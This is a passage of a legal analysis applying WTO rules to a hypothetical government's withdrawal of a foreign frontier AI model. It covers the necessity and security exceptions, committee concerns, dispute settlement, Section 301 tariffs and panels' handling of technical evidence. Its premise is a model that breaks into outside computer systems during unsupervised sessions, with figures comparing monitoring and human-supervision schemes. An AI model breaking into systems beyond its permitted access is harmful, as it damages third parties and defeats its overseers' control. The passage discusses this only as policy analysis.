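The sequence of proof matters as much as the criteria. A has to present evidence that its order is necessary, but it doesn't have to refute every possible alternative. B has to propose alternatives, and A then has to explain why they would be inadequate.

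This rule decided a large part of *US–Gambling*. The US said that its laws protected people from money laundering, fraud, compulsive gambling and gambling by children. The panel agreed that these were very important interests and that remote gambling posed special risks, for example because players are anonymous. But in 2004 it found the laws unnecessary because the US had turned down Antigua's invitation to negotiate. The Appellate Body reversed this finding, reasoning that a panel cannot compare negotiation with a ban because the result of negotiation is uncertain. Antigua had proposed nothing else that could replace the ban, so the US had shown that its laws were necessary.

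B would repeat Antigua's mistake if it only offered to discuss safeguards with A, because an offer of talks is not an alternative. B needs to describe a particular scheme in enough detail for a panel to compare it with a withdrawal.

### Two alternatives to withdrawal

B proposes two schemes. Under mandatory safeguards, anyone in A may use the model, but its developer must block any connection to outside networks that the customer hasn't approved and run a monitor that halts suspicious sessions. Under supervised access, only vetted organisations may use the model, and a trained person watches every session and can stop it.

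Suppose customers in A would run 100,000 long, unsupervised sessions a year, and the model breaks into an outside system in 12 of every 1,000. Without restrictions, it would cause 1,200 break-ins a year. The safeguards cut the rate to 3 in 1,000, which leaves 300. Supervised access doesn't change how the model behaves, but customers run only 5,000 sessions, so the model attempts 60 break-ins. The supervisors stop nine in ten, which leaves 6.

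| Measure | Break-ins a year | Share of sales in A that the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1,200 | 100% |
| Mandatory safeguards | 300 | 90% |
| Supervised access | 6 | 20% |
| Withdrawal | 0 | 0% |

If A will accept 10 break-ins a year, the safeguards are far from meeting that standard, but supervised access meets it. A's order is then unnecessary unless A can show that supervised access isn't available in practice. A might say that it would need 40 trained supervisors and that its regulator employs 15 people. B would answer that the developer will pay for the supervisors, and the two would then argue about whether A can trust supervisors paid by the developer.

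If A accepts no break-ins at all, both schemes fail. A would again cite *EC–Asbestos*, in which Canada, an asbestos exporter, argued that France could allow "controlled use" with safety precautions instead of a ban. The Appellate Body rejected this argument because France had decided to halt the spread of asbestos-related health risks, and controlled use would have let some of the risk continue.

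Any government that insists on zero risk therefore seems able to win its case. *United States Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, a legal commentary on the case, identifies an apparent contradiction in the necessity test. One interpretation is that a panel is supposed to weigh the restriction on trade, but if a government may insist on zero risk and every alternative leaves some risk, no loss of trade, however large, can make the measure unnecessary.

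But a panel doesn't have to accept A's description of its own policy. The Appellate Body called necessity an objective standard and let panels examine how a measure is designed and how it works. A government that tolerated no break-ins would be unlikely to leave its own 95-unit model untested. If that model ran 100,000 sessions a year and broke out in 1 of every 1,000, it would cause 100 break-ins a year, more than sixteen times as many as B's model would under supervision.

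All of this depends on the numbers, and a panel of trade specialists would need outside experts to check them.

### The rule against disguised protectionism

A necessary measure can still fail, because after considering its purpose the panel examines how the government applies it. The GATT and GATS exceptions each begin with a paragraph, called the chapeau, that applies to every defence listed below it. Under the chapeau, governments may not apply a measure in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where like conditions prevail", or to a disguised restriction on trade.

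The US lost *US–Gambling* at this stage because another federal law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races by telephone or online. The US argued that this civil law could not have implicitly repealed criminal laws. The panel was not persuaded, and the Appellate Body let that finding stand. The US had therefore failed to show that it applied its ban equally to foreign and domestic companies. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) called this one narrow issue that the US only needed to clarify.

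Antigua had also complained that the United States prosecuted Antiguan operators but not American ones. The panel accepted part of this, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding because it relied on only five cases, without evidence about the total number of suppliers, the pattern of enforcement and the reasons for not prosecuting. B therefore has to show that the law lets A's own models avoid the test altogether, since A's withdrawal of one foreign model isn't enough to prove discrimination.

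A should also avoid a mistake the US made. The US argued only that it did not discriminate at all, when it could have added that any discrimination was neither arbitrary nor unjustifiable. A's claim that the threshold applies to everybody is weak, so A would do better to defend the threshold as a reasonable guide to risk. It would still have to explain why it drew the line at 100.

### When a government invokes its security

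A might prefer to avoid these tests by calling its order a matter of national security. Under Article XXI of the GATT and Article XIV *bis* of the GATS, a government may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The security exceptions have no opening paragraph about discrimination, and the words "which it considers" give the government much more freedom than an ordinary necessity test.

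A WTO panel first interpreted the GATT's security exception in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods travelling through Russian territory to other countries. Russia argued that the panel had no authority to review Russia's decisions about its own security. The panel held that it had this authority and could decide for itself whether there was an emergency.

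The panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic disputes do not qualify unless they raise defence or military interests or threaten law and public order. The panel accepted that Russia's relations with Ukraine met this test. Other countries had imposed sanctions on Russia, and the UN General Assembly had passed resolutions about the situation. The panel did not have to decide who was to blame.

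After finding that there was an emergency, the panel let Russia define its own essential security interests, as long as it did so in good faith. Good faith bars a government from relabeling a trade interest as a security interest. Russia also had to show that its restrictions were not implausible as a way of protecting those interests. It met that requirement and won the case.

A would probably fail at the first step, because a commercial model that breaks into computers doesn't by itself create a crisis between A and B. A's argument would be stronger if the model had broken into A's power grid during a military stand-off with B. Shang and Du think AI sanctions can qualify if the situation behind them is serious enough, and that the remaining requirements are fairly easy to meet. Their example is a proposal for EU export controls on surveillance technology for Hong Kong. That proposal arose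 from an international political dispute, and a regulator with only a bad test result has no comparable dispute to cite.

Another part of the exception covers trade that supplies armed forces, directly or indirectly. It might fit some export controls on frontier models, such as a ban on selling them to a foreign army. It seems less likely to justify keeping B's commercial model out of A.

In 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each brought a case, and the US defended the tariffs by pointing to the effects of excess steelmaking capacity around the world. In December 2022 the panels ruled in all four cases that this did not amount to an emergency in international relations, so the security exception did not excuse the tariffs.

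The US government rejected the rulings. It has long maintained that each state judges its own security, so a panel can only note that a government has invoked the exception. In this view, the words "which it considers" also apply to whether there is an emergency.

A practical argument for the US position is that governments are responsible for protecting their people, and few would readmit a model they thought dangerous because three trade specialists saw no emergency. But if a government alone could decide whether one of the listed circumstances existed, listing them would be pointless, because any government could escape a trade promise by claiming that one did. A would have a particular reason to make that claim, because a panel that could not review its order would never examine its threshold.

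### How much room the tests leave

*The WTO Disciplines and Trade in Products Powered by Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI products are subject to WTO rules, but that the exceptions for public morals and security let governments balance trade against other interests. Shang and Du reach a similar conclusion about public morals. WTO panels define public morals as a community's "standards of right and wrong conduct" and give each country considerable freedom to apply its own values.

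In *EC–Seal Products* (2014), the panel accepted that the EU's concern for seal welfare was a moral one after looking at the text and history of the EU's law and, to a limited extent, a public survey. If a society may restrict trade because of how hunters kill seals, it can surely do so because software attacks other people's computers.

The weakness in Shang and Du's argument is that it assumes a measure also passes the necessity test and satisfies the opening paragraph, which is harder than having a good aim. The US and the EU both showed that their aims were genuine and their measures necessary, but lost under the opening paragraph. The EU lost because its exemption for seals hunted by Inuit communities favoured Greenland over Canada in practice.

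The complaining country has to propose the alternatives, which is another reason for optimism and helped the US a great deal. Our World Is Not for Sale, a network of campaigners against WTO expansion, argued in 2005 that the US had benefited from Antigua's inadequate arguments and that its laws had not been shown to comply with the GATS in any deeper sense. A frontier developer would be much better prepared, because it knows its own model and could cite the US government's decision to let vetted customers back into Mythos 5 before lifting its order. A therefore shouldn't count on B making Antigua's mistake.

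Critics who think the rules favour trade are right that governments can find themselves bound by promises they never meant to make. Many governments' old commitments on computer services may already cover AI. The critics are also right that a complete ban can break a promise even if it treats everyone alike. But a breach only means that the government has to justify its ban, and the US did show that its gambling laws were necessary. The commentary on *US–Gambling* points out that a broad reading of market access may also make governments very reluctant to promise it in future, which would not help trade.

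The critics' best point may be that trade law leaves governments unsure whether their safety rules are allowed. *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine, 2024) finds the EU's AI Act difficult to evaluate under WTO agreements because the agreements' rules are not suited to the technology. A large economy can accept this uncertainty and defend its law later, but a small country might drop a sensible safety rule because its lawyers can't say whether it would survive a challenge. It's hard to tell how often this happens, since there is little record of rules that governments never adopt.

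The critics also object that trade law treats safety only as an exception, which the government has to prove. This is true of the GATT and the GATS, but under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement the complaining country has to show that a rule restricts trade too much. So a government would start in a better position defending a rule about robots than a rule about the online model they use.

The tests give a government fairly wide latitude in how much safety it seeks, but they are much stricter about whether it holds its own companies to the same standard. In the withdrawal case, A would probably lose because of its threshold, but it could comply by lowering the threshold to 90 units and testing its own model. If that model also broke out, A could withdraw both, and B's developer would still be out of the market even though B had won its case.

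## What trade bodies can settle and enforce

Winning a trade case helps B only if the trade body can make A take part and act on the ruling. A government that objects to another's AI rule can raise it in a WTO committee, sue at the WTO, or impose tariffs on its own without a ruling. A committee can question A but cannot rule against it. A WTO panel can rule against A, but since 2019 the losing government has had an easy way to stop the ruling from taking effect.

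### Raising a concern in committee

The TBT Agreement requires governments to notify other WTO members of a planned technical regulation if it departs from international standards and may significantly affect trade. Any member can then raise a specific trade concern, which is a complaint about another member's measure that the WTO's TBT Committee discusses without litigation. Other governments can support the complaint, and the government responsible replies. Most concerns are about drafts, which a government can still change easily. By late 2025 members had submitted more than 61,000 notifications and raised 886 concerns.

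Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, examined how well this works for digital products. The WTO's database had 28 concerns in the three clearly digital categories of cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and the Internet of Things. A wider keyword search added 19, for a total of 47 by the summer of 2025. Lachmann included only concerns about the product itself, not those solely about testing arrangements or a failure to notify. The measure also had to reach beyond the product's physical parts, so Lachmann excluded a rule on wireless chargers but kept one affecting operating system updates. Lachmann then read the committee's minutes to see whether governments were asking for information or challenging the content of a measure.

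Governments raised 25 of the 47 concerns after the start of 2020. Of all 47, 19 were about Chinese measures, 16 about EU measures and only three about US measures, probably because the United States has few comprehensive digital rules to complain about. The United States raised 25 concerns, China 21, the EU 18 and Japan 17, which adds up to more than 47 because several governments can raise the same concern. China raised 14 of the 16 concerns about EU measures. Smaller developing countries hardly took part.

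Before 2015 most of the complaints were requests for information. Since then governments have increasingly challenged the measures themselves, and many of these discussions have made no progress. By November 2025 governments had raised concerns about China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and its Encryption Law 27 times. They raised a concern about India's telecommunications rules 30 times between 2010 and 2020, and another about an older set of Chinese information security rules 37 times between 2011 and 2023. When three Chinese measures were discussed at a meeting in June 2018, both sides mostly referred to what they had said last time.

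Raising a concern repeatedly can still help. Lachmann thinks that the concern about India's rules may have helped to delay them, since India kept postponing the date they took effect. China dropped a regulation on insurers' computer systems after other governments had raised it in the committee. But raising concerns seems to work worst on laws to which a government has tied its reputation, such as the EU's AI Act.

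### What happened to China's eight points

China raised the proposed AI Act in the TBT Committee in March 2022 and made eight suggestions. It suggested that the EU narrow its definition of an AI system, which China thought too broad, and change the penalties. China also worried about officials' access to source code.

At the March and July meetings, the EU replied that its definition overlapped with the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. In later meetings China shortened its list and stopped asking for a new definition. The EU did reword the definition before adopting the Act, but the final version is still broad, so Lachmann doubts that China influenced it. The EU also responded to China's more specific points by explaining what the Act meant, without taking suggestions.

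Lachmann quotes an earlier study of this concern by Milena da Fonseca Azevedo, which found "no deep discussions on the merits or proposal of technical solutions". A shorter list might mean that the EU's explanations had satisfied China on some points, or that China had given up on them. The minutes can't show which, and they don't cover what the two governments said to each other in private.

The WTO takes a more favourable view of such talks, and *Trading with Intelligence*, a report by its staff, argues that specific trade concerns can help to ease tensions over AI before they become disputes. The raw numbers support this. Members have raised 886 concerns in the TBT Committee but brought only 57 disputes involving the TBT Agreement, and none of the 47 digital concerns has become a dispute. In the Council for Trade in Goods, which oversees the committee, governments reported in 2025 that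 they had wholly or partly resolved 97 concerns, nearly half of the total.

These numbers don't show that talking prevented the disputes, because nobody knows how many complaints would otherwise have gone to litigation. A government may also decline to sue because it expects the loser to block the ruling. The TBT Committee's own records contain much less evidence of resolved concerns than the council's. Governments have marked 25 of the committee's concerns as wholly or partly resolved, and none of them is digital.

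Governments still use the committees. In June 2026, China objected in the WTO's services council that the EU would use "non-technical risks" to identify countries that pose cybersecurity concerns under its revised Cybersecurity Act, according to Kanth (2026), reporting for the Third World Network, an advocacy group.

In the withdrawal case, B should have raised A's 100-unit threshold while it was still a draft. A would have had to explain the number on the record before withdrawing anyone's model. That would help B later, because a panel would compare the explanation with A's defence. Governments answering digital concerns have largely stopped objecting that their rules cover services, and the EU did not use that objection to avoid discussing the AI Act, though A could still try it.

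### From consultation to retaliation

If talks fail, B can bring a WTO case, starting with a request for consultations with A. The two governments then have 60 days to settle the matter themselves. If they don't, B can ask the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body for a panel. A can block the first request, but at the next meeting the panel goes ahead unless every member, including B, agrees to stop it. Governments accept this process when they join the WTO, so B can still bring a case without A's consent, even though other parts of the WTO's authority no longer work.

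The rules give the panel nine months at most to report, though panels often take longer. If A loses, it gets a "reasonable period" to comply, normally no more than 15 months. If B thinks A has not complied, it can ask a panel to decide whether it has. A can offer compensation, such as lower tariffs on other products. If they can't agree on compensation, B can ask for permission to retaliate by suspending promises it made to A, usually by raising tariffs. Members grant the request unless they all oppose it. The retaliation may not exceed the trade B is losing, and B gets nothing for past losses. Arbitrators settle any dispute over the amount.

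Antigua went through nearly all of these steps after winning *US–Gambling*. It started the case in March 2003 and won the appeal in April 2005. In March 2007 a second panel found that the United States had still not complied. Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and in December 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million. They reasoned that the US could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races, where its laws appeared to favour American companies, so Antigua could claim only for the loss of that market.

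Antigua buys so little from the United States that tariffs would have hurt mainly Antiguans. The arbitrators therefore let it suspend its protection of American intellectual property. WTO members formally authorised this in January 2013, almost ten years after the case began, and the US had still not complied. Meanwhile, the US had begun to remove gambling from its GATS schedule, which governments may do if they compensate the members affected.

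How much B could retaliate would depend on how the arbitrators thought A could have complied. Suppose the developer sold €2 billion a year in A before the withdrawal. If A could have complied by allowing supervised access, under which the developer keeps 20% of its sales, B could retaliate by €400 million a year. If A could have complied by testing its own 95-unit model and leaving B's off the market, the arbitrators might find that B had lost almost nothing. B's lawyers would therefore need to show that A broke its promise and that a lawful policy would have left the model on sale.

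The delay is a bigger problem for AI than it was for gambling. Nine months for the panel and 15 months to comply add up to two years, while developers release new frontier models every few months. The withdrawn model would be obsolete before B could retaliate. B would do better to treat the case as being about the threshold, which will also cover the developer's next model.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

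WTO members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal against it is pending. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three members to hear each case. Governments fill the seats by consensus, so one government can block any appointment, and the United States has done so until too few members were left to hear a case. A losing government can now appeal "into the void", as trade lawyers call it, and the report stays without legal force.

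The United States has used this tactic itself. Panels rejected its security defence of the steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022, and it appealed all four rulings the next month.

On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members, for the 102nd time, that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the US refused because it believes the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members never agreed to. The US had listed 56 examples of this from 2000 to 2019. It also rejected the argument that the Appellate Body should operate fully while members discuss reform.

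The American complaint is serious. A legislature can rewrite a statute that a national court has misread, but WTO members amend their agreements so rarely that an Appellate Body ruling is in practice almost impossible to correct. AI would make this worse, since so many of the rules predate it. But the blockade is a blunt remedy, because it lets governments escape rulings that nobody thinks exceeded the agreements, including rulings that the United States wins.

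Other members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under a WTO dispute rule that lets governments agree to arbitration. It covers only disputes between its participants, who promise to send any appeals to arbitrators. The arbitrators' awards are binding and can lead to the same authorised retaliation. By March 2026 the MPIA had 61 members, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. They include the EU, China, Japan and Brazil, but not the United States.

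Arbitrators had decided two appeals under the MPIA by then. The first, in 2022, concerned Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Europe. The second, in 2025, was a technology dispute in which the EU had complained that Chinese courts stopped patent owners from suing outside China. The panel had largely sided with China, but the EU won a partial reversal on appeal. In February 2026 the EU asked for another panel, this time over Chinese courts that set worldwide royalties for patents on technologies such as 5G, as Agence Europe's *EU refers China to WTO panel in response to Chinese trade practices* reported.

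Only two appeals have reached the arbitrators, but the promise not to appeal into the void also affects cases that never get that far. The WTO's director-general counted 22 new disputes in the two years to March 2026. In that time, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal, and the parties settled eight other disputes. Sometimes a panel report helps the parties negotiate. China and Türkiye have had one on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles since July 2026, and they keep asking the WTO to postpone its adoption while they talk.

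There is little sign that the Appellate Body will return soon. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026), written by Peter Ungphakorn, describes talks in which members were still debating how to discuss reform, with some outcome planned for the ministerial conference in 2028. Members are discussing dispute settlement separately, and in September 2026 they agreed they needed to relearn the system's history first. An October session covered, among other things, making panel reports final, which would abolish appeals altogether, including appeals into the void. Any such change needs the consent of the United States and of every government that prefers to keep the right to appeal.

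### Tariffs without a ruling

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 gives the United States a quicker domestic remedy, letting the US Trade Representative investigate a foreign government's practices and respond with tariffs. Its definition of commerce includes services, so the WTO debate over whether a model is a good or a service doesn't arise.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), anyone affected can petition for an investigation, or the Trade Representative can open one without a petition. The office must publish a notice, invite comments and ask the foreign government for consultations. If it finds that the government has broken a trade agreement, it must act, and the response must match the burden on American commerce. If it finds only that a practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory", it can choose whether to act. The measures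 lapse after four years unless someone asks to continue them.

The statute also requires the Trade Representative to use a trade agreement's own dispute procedure where one applies and consultations have failed. From 1995 until 2017 the United States mostly did so, using Section 301 to prepare WTO cases. WTO rules also require members to use the WTO's procedure rather than decide for themselves that another member has broken a WTO commitment and then retaliate. But a Section 301 complaint that a practice is unreasonable need not allege a broken commitment, so the United States can try to stay outside that rule.

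The tariffs themselves can still break WTO commitments. Starting in 2018, the first Trump administration used Section 301 to put tariffs on about $370 billion of Chinese imports over technology transfer and intellectual property. At China's request, a WTO panel reviewed the tariffs and ruled against them in 2020. The US appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case, and the tariffs stayed.

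Investigations used to take about a year, but they have become much faster. In 2026 the Trade Representative took 82 days to reach a decision against 60 economies over imports made with forced labour (Covington, *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration*, 2026). The resulting tariffs took effect on 24 July, hours after the office announced them. American courts have restrained tariffs more than the WTO has. The Supreme Court struck down an earlier set in February 2026, which is partly why the administration turned to Section 301.

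### The threat over Europe's technology fines

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million after finding that the company unfairly favoured its own search services and kept app developers from steering customers to offers outside its app store. The next day President Trump announced a Section 301 investigation, to begin "immediately", and said the penalties "will be entirely reversed". CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* listed earlier EU fines on Apple, Meta and Amazon among the grievances.

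The dispute concerned competition fines, not the AI Act. Mason reported in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that the Commission had fined Google under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how large platforms can use their position against rivals. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that, days earlier, American lawmakers had asked Trump to investigate that law and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. The AI Office did not yet have the power to fine AI developers.

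The investigation seems never to have formally begun. The European Commission answered the threat by offering talks to calm tensions (Euronews, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*, 2026). In August the Trade Representative's office had not yet opened the case but expected to soon, according to Insider.gr's *Η νέα στρατηγική των Βρυξελλών απέναντι στις απειλές για δασμούς*. The same article quotes Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, on the EU's plan to buy time through dialogue. The Congressional Research Service's November update lists six investigations opened since 2025, none of which concerns EU technology fines. On 28 November a Townhall opinion piece, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging Trump to formally open the investigation.

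The US may be able to put pressure on the EU without a separate technology case. On 25 November the US Trade Representative announced findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) reports proposed tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods, with an alternative rate of 20% if the US finds consultations or the EU's existing commitments unsatisfactory. Hearings start on 25 January 2027. If the Commission opens proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, as Bloomberg's sources expect, the US will still be deciding which rate to charge. Nobody has shown that this has influenced the Commission, but an official considering a large fine on an American developer would surely be aware of the pending tariff decision.

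Brazil has gone to the WTO instead. After a Section 301 investigation into several matters, including digital trade and electronic payments, the US imposed a 25% tariff on Brazil in July 2026. Brazil also faces the 12.5% forced-labour tariff, so the extra tariffs on some of its goods now total 37.5%. It held consultations with the US on 25 September and asked for a panel on 24 November. The US blocked this first request by objecting that its investigations addressed longstanding concerns about Brazilian policies, but it can't block a second.

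Brazil can therefore get a hearing even though the United States doesn't want one. If Brazil wins, though, the US can block the ruling from taking legal force by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Brazil's membership of the MPIA won't help because the US never joined. Brazil could still use the ruling at home, because a 2022 law lets its government retaliate when an opponent appeals to the empty Appellate Body. The EU adopted a similar rule in 2021. The WTO would not have authorised that retaliation, so the US could treat it as a new provocation.

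### If B is the United States, China or Japan

All three countries can raise the withdrawal case in committee and get a panel. Their options after that depend on whether the MPIA covers both sides and on how much damage B's tariffs could do to A.

| If B is | A is in the MPIA | A is outside the MPIA | Tariffs without a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | A must accept arbitration of its appeal | A can appeal into the void | Little practice of using them |
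| China | A must accept arbitration of its appeal | A can appeal into the void | Likely, as against the US in 2018 |
| United States | A can appeal into the void | A can appeal into the void | Section 301 |

Japan would probably use the WTO most fully. When China drafted a security standard for office devices, Japan raised it in the TBT Committee in July 2022, in the Committee on Market Access in October and in the Council for Trade in Goods in November. Lachmann reads Japan's latest statements as a sign that its worries had eased. Raising the issue repeatedly might fail if A's government were as committed to its threshold as the EU was to the AI Act, but Japan could then sue. If A were an MPIA member, as the EU is, Japan would end up with a binding award and, if A ignored it, a right to retaliate.

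China has the same legal rights, but it may be less willing to use them. Both it and the EU belong to the MPIA, so the empty Appellate Body doesn't explain why China never sued over the AI Act. China may have thought its case weak, or the harm too small. Or, as Lachmann suggests, governments may not want a ruling against a kind of measure they might use themselves. China has had to answer more digital trade concerns than anyone else. A ruling that A may not set thresholds to suit its own developers would be awkward for any government whose rules favour its own companies.

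China could also act alone. It answered the American tariffs of 2018 with tariffs on $100 billion of US goods, without waiting for a panel to rule.

The United States could win before a panel, but A could keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases because the United States blocks appointments to it. A could do this even if it belonged to the MPIA, because its promise not to make such appeals covers only other participants. To get a binding ruling on A's threshold, the United States would have to join the MPIA, agree with A on arbitration for this case or stop blocking appointments.

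The US government would more likely use Section 301. Suppose A exports €40 billion of goods a year to the United States. A 5% tariff would cost up to €2 billion a year if trade stayed the same, five times the €400 million that WTO arbitrators might allow. American importers would pay part of this, but A's exporters would soon ask their government whether the dispute over one model was worth the tariffs. The pressure would be the same even if A's threshold were fair and the model really had broken into thousands of computers, because no one outside the US government would have to examine the test results before the tariffs began.

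## How judges without technical training judge technical risk

Once a tribunal takes the withdrawal case, its members, who will probably be trade lawyers and former diplomats, have to examine the test results. They need the technical competence to find and weigh facts, such as how often the model breaks into other people's systems, but not to decide how many break-ins a country should tolerate.

WTO law largely leaves governments to decide how much risk to accept. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), a dispute over Europe's ban on beef from cattle given growth hormones, Norway argued that one country is free to aim for close to zero deaths from a substance while another accepts one death per million people a year. The WTO's Appellate Body agreed that choosing this level is an important right, though not an unlimited one.

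Facts and values are hard to separate in practice. The WTO panel in *EC–Hormones* tried to keep scientific "risk assessment" apart from political "risk management", so it excluded the danger that farmers would misuse the hormones, which it saw as a problem of control, not science. The Appellate Body rejected that approach because the trade agreement never mentions risk management and governments may assess risk in the real world, "where people live and work and die". A government could therefore count the danger that customers will strip out a model's safeguards, but it would have to study that danger first. The EU lost this point because it had never properly assessed how much misuse there was.

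### Where a panel gets its expertise

Walsh (2008) noted that WTO panels had so far consisted of trade diplomats, lawyers and economists, and argued that they couldn't properly handle disputes heavy in science even with help from outside experts. In *Costa Rica–Avocados*, a dispute about import rules meant to keep out a plant disease, the panel wrote that its members lacked expertise on the scientific issues, according to the WTO's index of its case law. Costa Rica had objected that the case was mainly legal and didn't need experts, a position that would benefit any defendant with weak science.

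A WTO panel can question individual experts, ask a group of experts to write a joint report, or put questions to an outside organisation. Panels do this less often than one might expect. By May 2012 the WTO had appointed panels for 206 disputes. In *Experts in WTO Dispute Settlement*, Marceau and Hawkins (2012) counted at least 13 disputes in which panels used scientific experts and at least 19 more in which they consulted other international organisations, often about money, customs or intellectual property.

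The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) provides for technical expert groups, and the WTO's general dispute rules provide for similar "expert review groups". Under the general rules, officials of the governments in dispute can't serve, and citizens of those countries can serve only if both sides agree or the panel can't find the expertise elsewhere. No panel had set up an expert review group by August 2022. Panels prefer individual experts, who give them a range of opinions and cost less, and have consulted them even in cases under the TBT Agreement, which mentions only groups.

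An expert group on frontier models would be especially hard to fill. If B were the United States, the citizenship rule would exclude many of the people who have trained such a model, and the rule on officials would exclude the staff of A's and B's testing institutes. The panel would probably have to rely on its exception for expertise it can't find elsewhere.

Choosing individual experts also takes time. After losing *EC–Hormones*, the EU adopted a new ban in 2003 based on new studies, but the United States and Canada kept their retaliatory tariffs, so the EU brought its own case, *US–Continued Suspension*. According to the WTO's appeal report, the panel adopted its procedure for choosing experts on 25 November 2005 and collected 71 names. Forty were available and 35 sent their details, but one side or another objected to all but one of them. The panel announced its six choices on 24 March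 2006, four months after it started, and the Appellate Body later found that two of the six were not impartial enough.

In the hormones cases, the panels could at least consult the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, and a joint United Nations expert committee that had already assessed the hormones. No international body has a comparable record of assessing frontier AI models.

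Experts may help a panel understand a case, but they may not make the case for one side. In *Japan–Agricultural Products II*, the panel ruled for the United States based on an alternative test that the experts had suggested and the United States had never proposed, and the Appellate Body reversed the ruling for that reason. So if an expert thought of a better safeguard than B's two schemes, B couldn't win with it unless B had argued for it.

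In *Australia–Apples* the Appellate Body added that a panel can't ask scientists to decide whether an alternative meets the government's chosen level of protection. An expert could estimate that supervised access would leave six break-ins a year. The panel itself has to decide whether six is few enough under A's own standard, because that is a legal question.

### How closely a panel re-examines the science

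The standard of review is how closely a tribunal re-examines a government's judgement of risk. In *EC–Hormones* the Appellate Body rejected both extremes. It thought panels were "poorly suited" to redoing the science, but that they couldn't simply accept the government's findings either, because they must assess the facts objectively.

The case arose under the SPS Agreement, the WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant disease. The agreement requires governments to base their measures on a risk assessment, and the Appellate Body took this to mean that the assessment must reasonably support the measure. The agreement wouldn't cover an AI model that breaks into computers, because it deals with dangers such as toxins and pests. But most of the WTO's case law on scientific evidence comes from SPS disputes, and the Appellate Body has applied some of it in GATT cases.

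The EU lost the 1998 WTO case over its ban on hormone-treated beef because its evidence didn't support the ban. Several of the reports it cited had concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. Others showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but didn't cover the residues left in meat.

One of the panel's experts, Dr Lucier, estimated that of every million women, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, one of them because of meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body calculated that this could mean up to 371 cancers in the EU, which then had 371 million people. It had applied a rate for women to the whole population, including men, so the figure should be about half that. The error was small, in a footnote, and didn't affect the result. The Appellate Body gave the estimate little weight because Dr Lucier hadn't studied the meat residues specifically.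 But the error shows how easily good lawyers can misread a simple risk figure, and the figures for a frontier model will be more complicated.

In the withdrawal case, a study showing that large models can hack would be like the general cancer studies. A is in a better position than the EU was because it also has results from the model it withdrew.

A government doesn't have to put a number on the risk. The WTO's Appellate Body found no minimum size of risk in the SPS Agreement, and in *EC–Asbestos* (2001) it confirmed that a government may describe a risk in words under the GATT too. But a government can't rely on the purely theoretical doubt that remains because science can never prove a product completely safe.

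In *EC–Asbestos*, Canada also argued that the panel should have followed the greater weight of the evidence. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, ruling that a government may rely in good faith on scientific opinion that is "divergent, but qualified and respected" and doesn't have to follow the majority. France had little need for this rule, because all four of the panel's experts agreed that the asbestos was dangerous, and international bodies had recognised since 1977 that it causes cancer. A government restricting AI might need it much more, since AI researchers disagree about far larger questions.

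The risk of human extinction is the most extreme example. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) accept that there is no scientific consensus on how likely it is, but argue that governments must regulate anyway under the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against irreversible harm. In *EC–Hormones*, the WTO Appellate Body declined to decide whether this principle binds all states. It held that precaution can't replace a risk assessment, but that panels should remember that responsible governments tend to be careful when lives are at stake.

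General evidence of catastrophic risk would probably help A defend its duty to test all large models, because the rule is as general as the evidence. It would help much less to justify withdrawing one particular model, because that requires evidence about the model itself.

The Appellate Body gave its fullest account of the standard in *US–Continued Suspension* (2008). A panel must identify the science behind a measure and check that it comes from a qualified and respected source, that the government's conclusions follow from that science, and that the results of the risk assessment are strong enough to warrant the measure. The panel doesn't decide whether the assessment is correct. It may not ask its experts whether they would have reached the same conclusion, and it shouldn't automatically side with most of them.

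The blog comment *Administrative Law Tools and the "Mood" of the Appellate Body decision* (2008) compares this to administrative law, in which courts review the decisions of government agencies. The National Agricultural Law Center, an American research centre, reads the ruling as giving countries more room to differ while still holding them to rigorous science. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings against the EU's ban but could not establish whether the ban was lawful. By then, more than twelve years had passed since the United States first complained.

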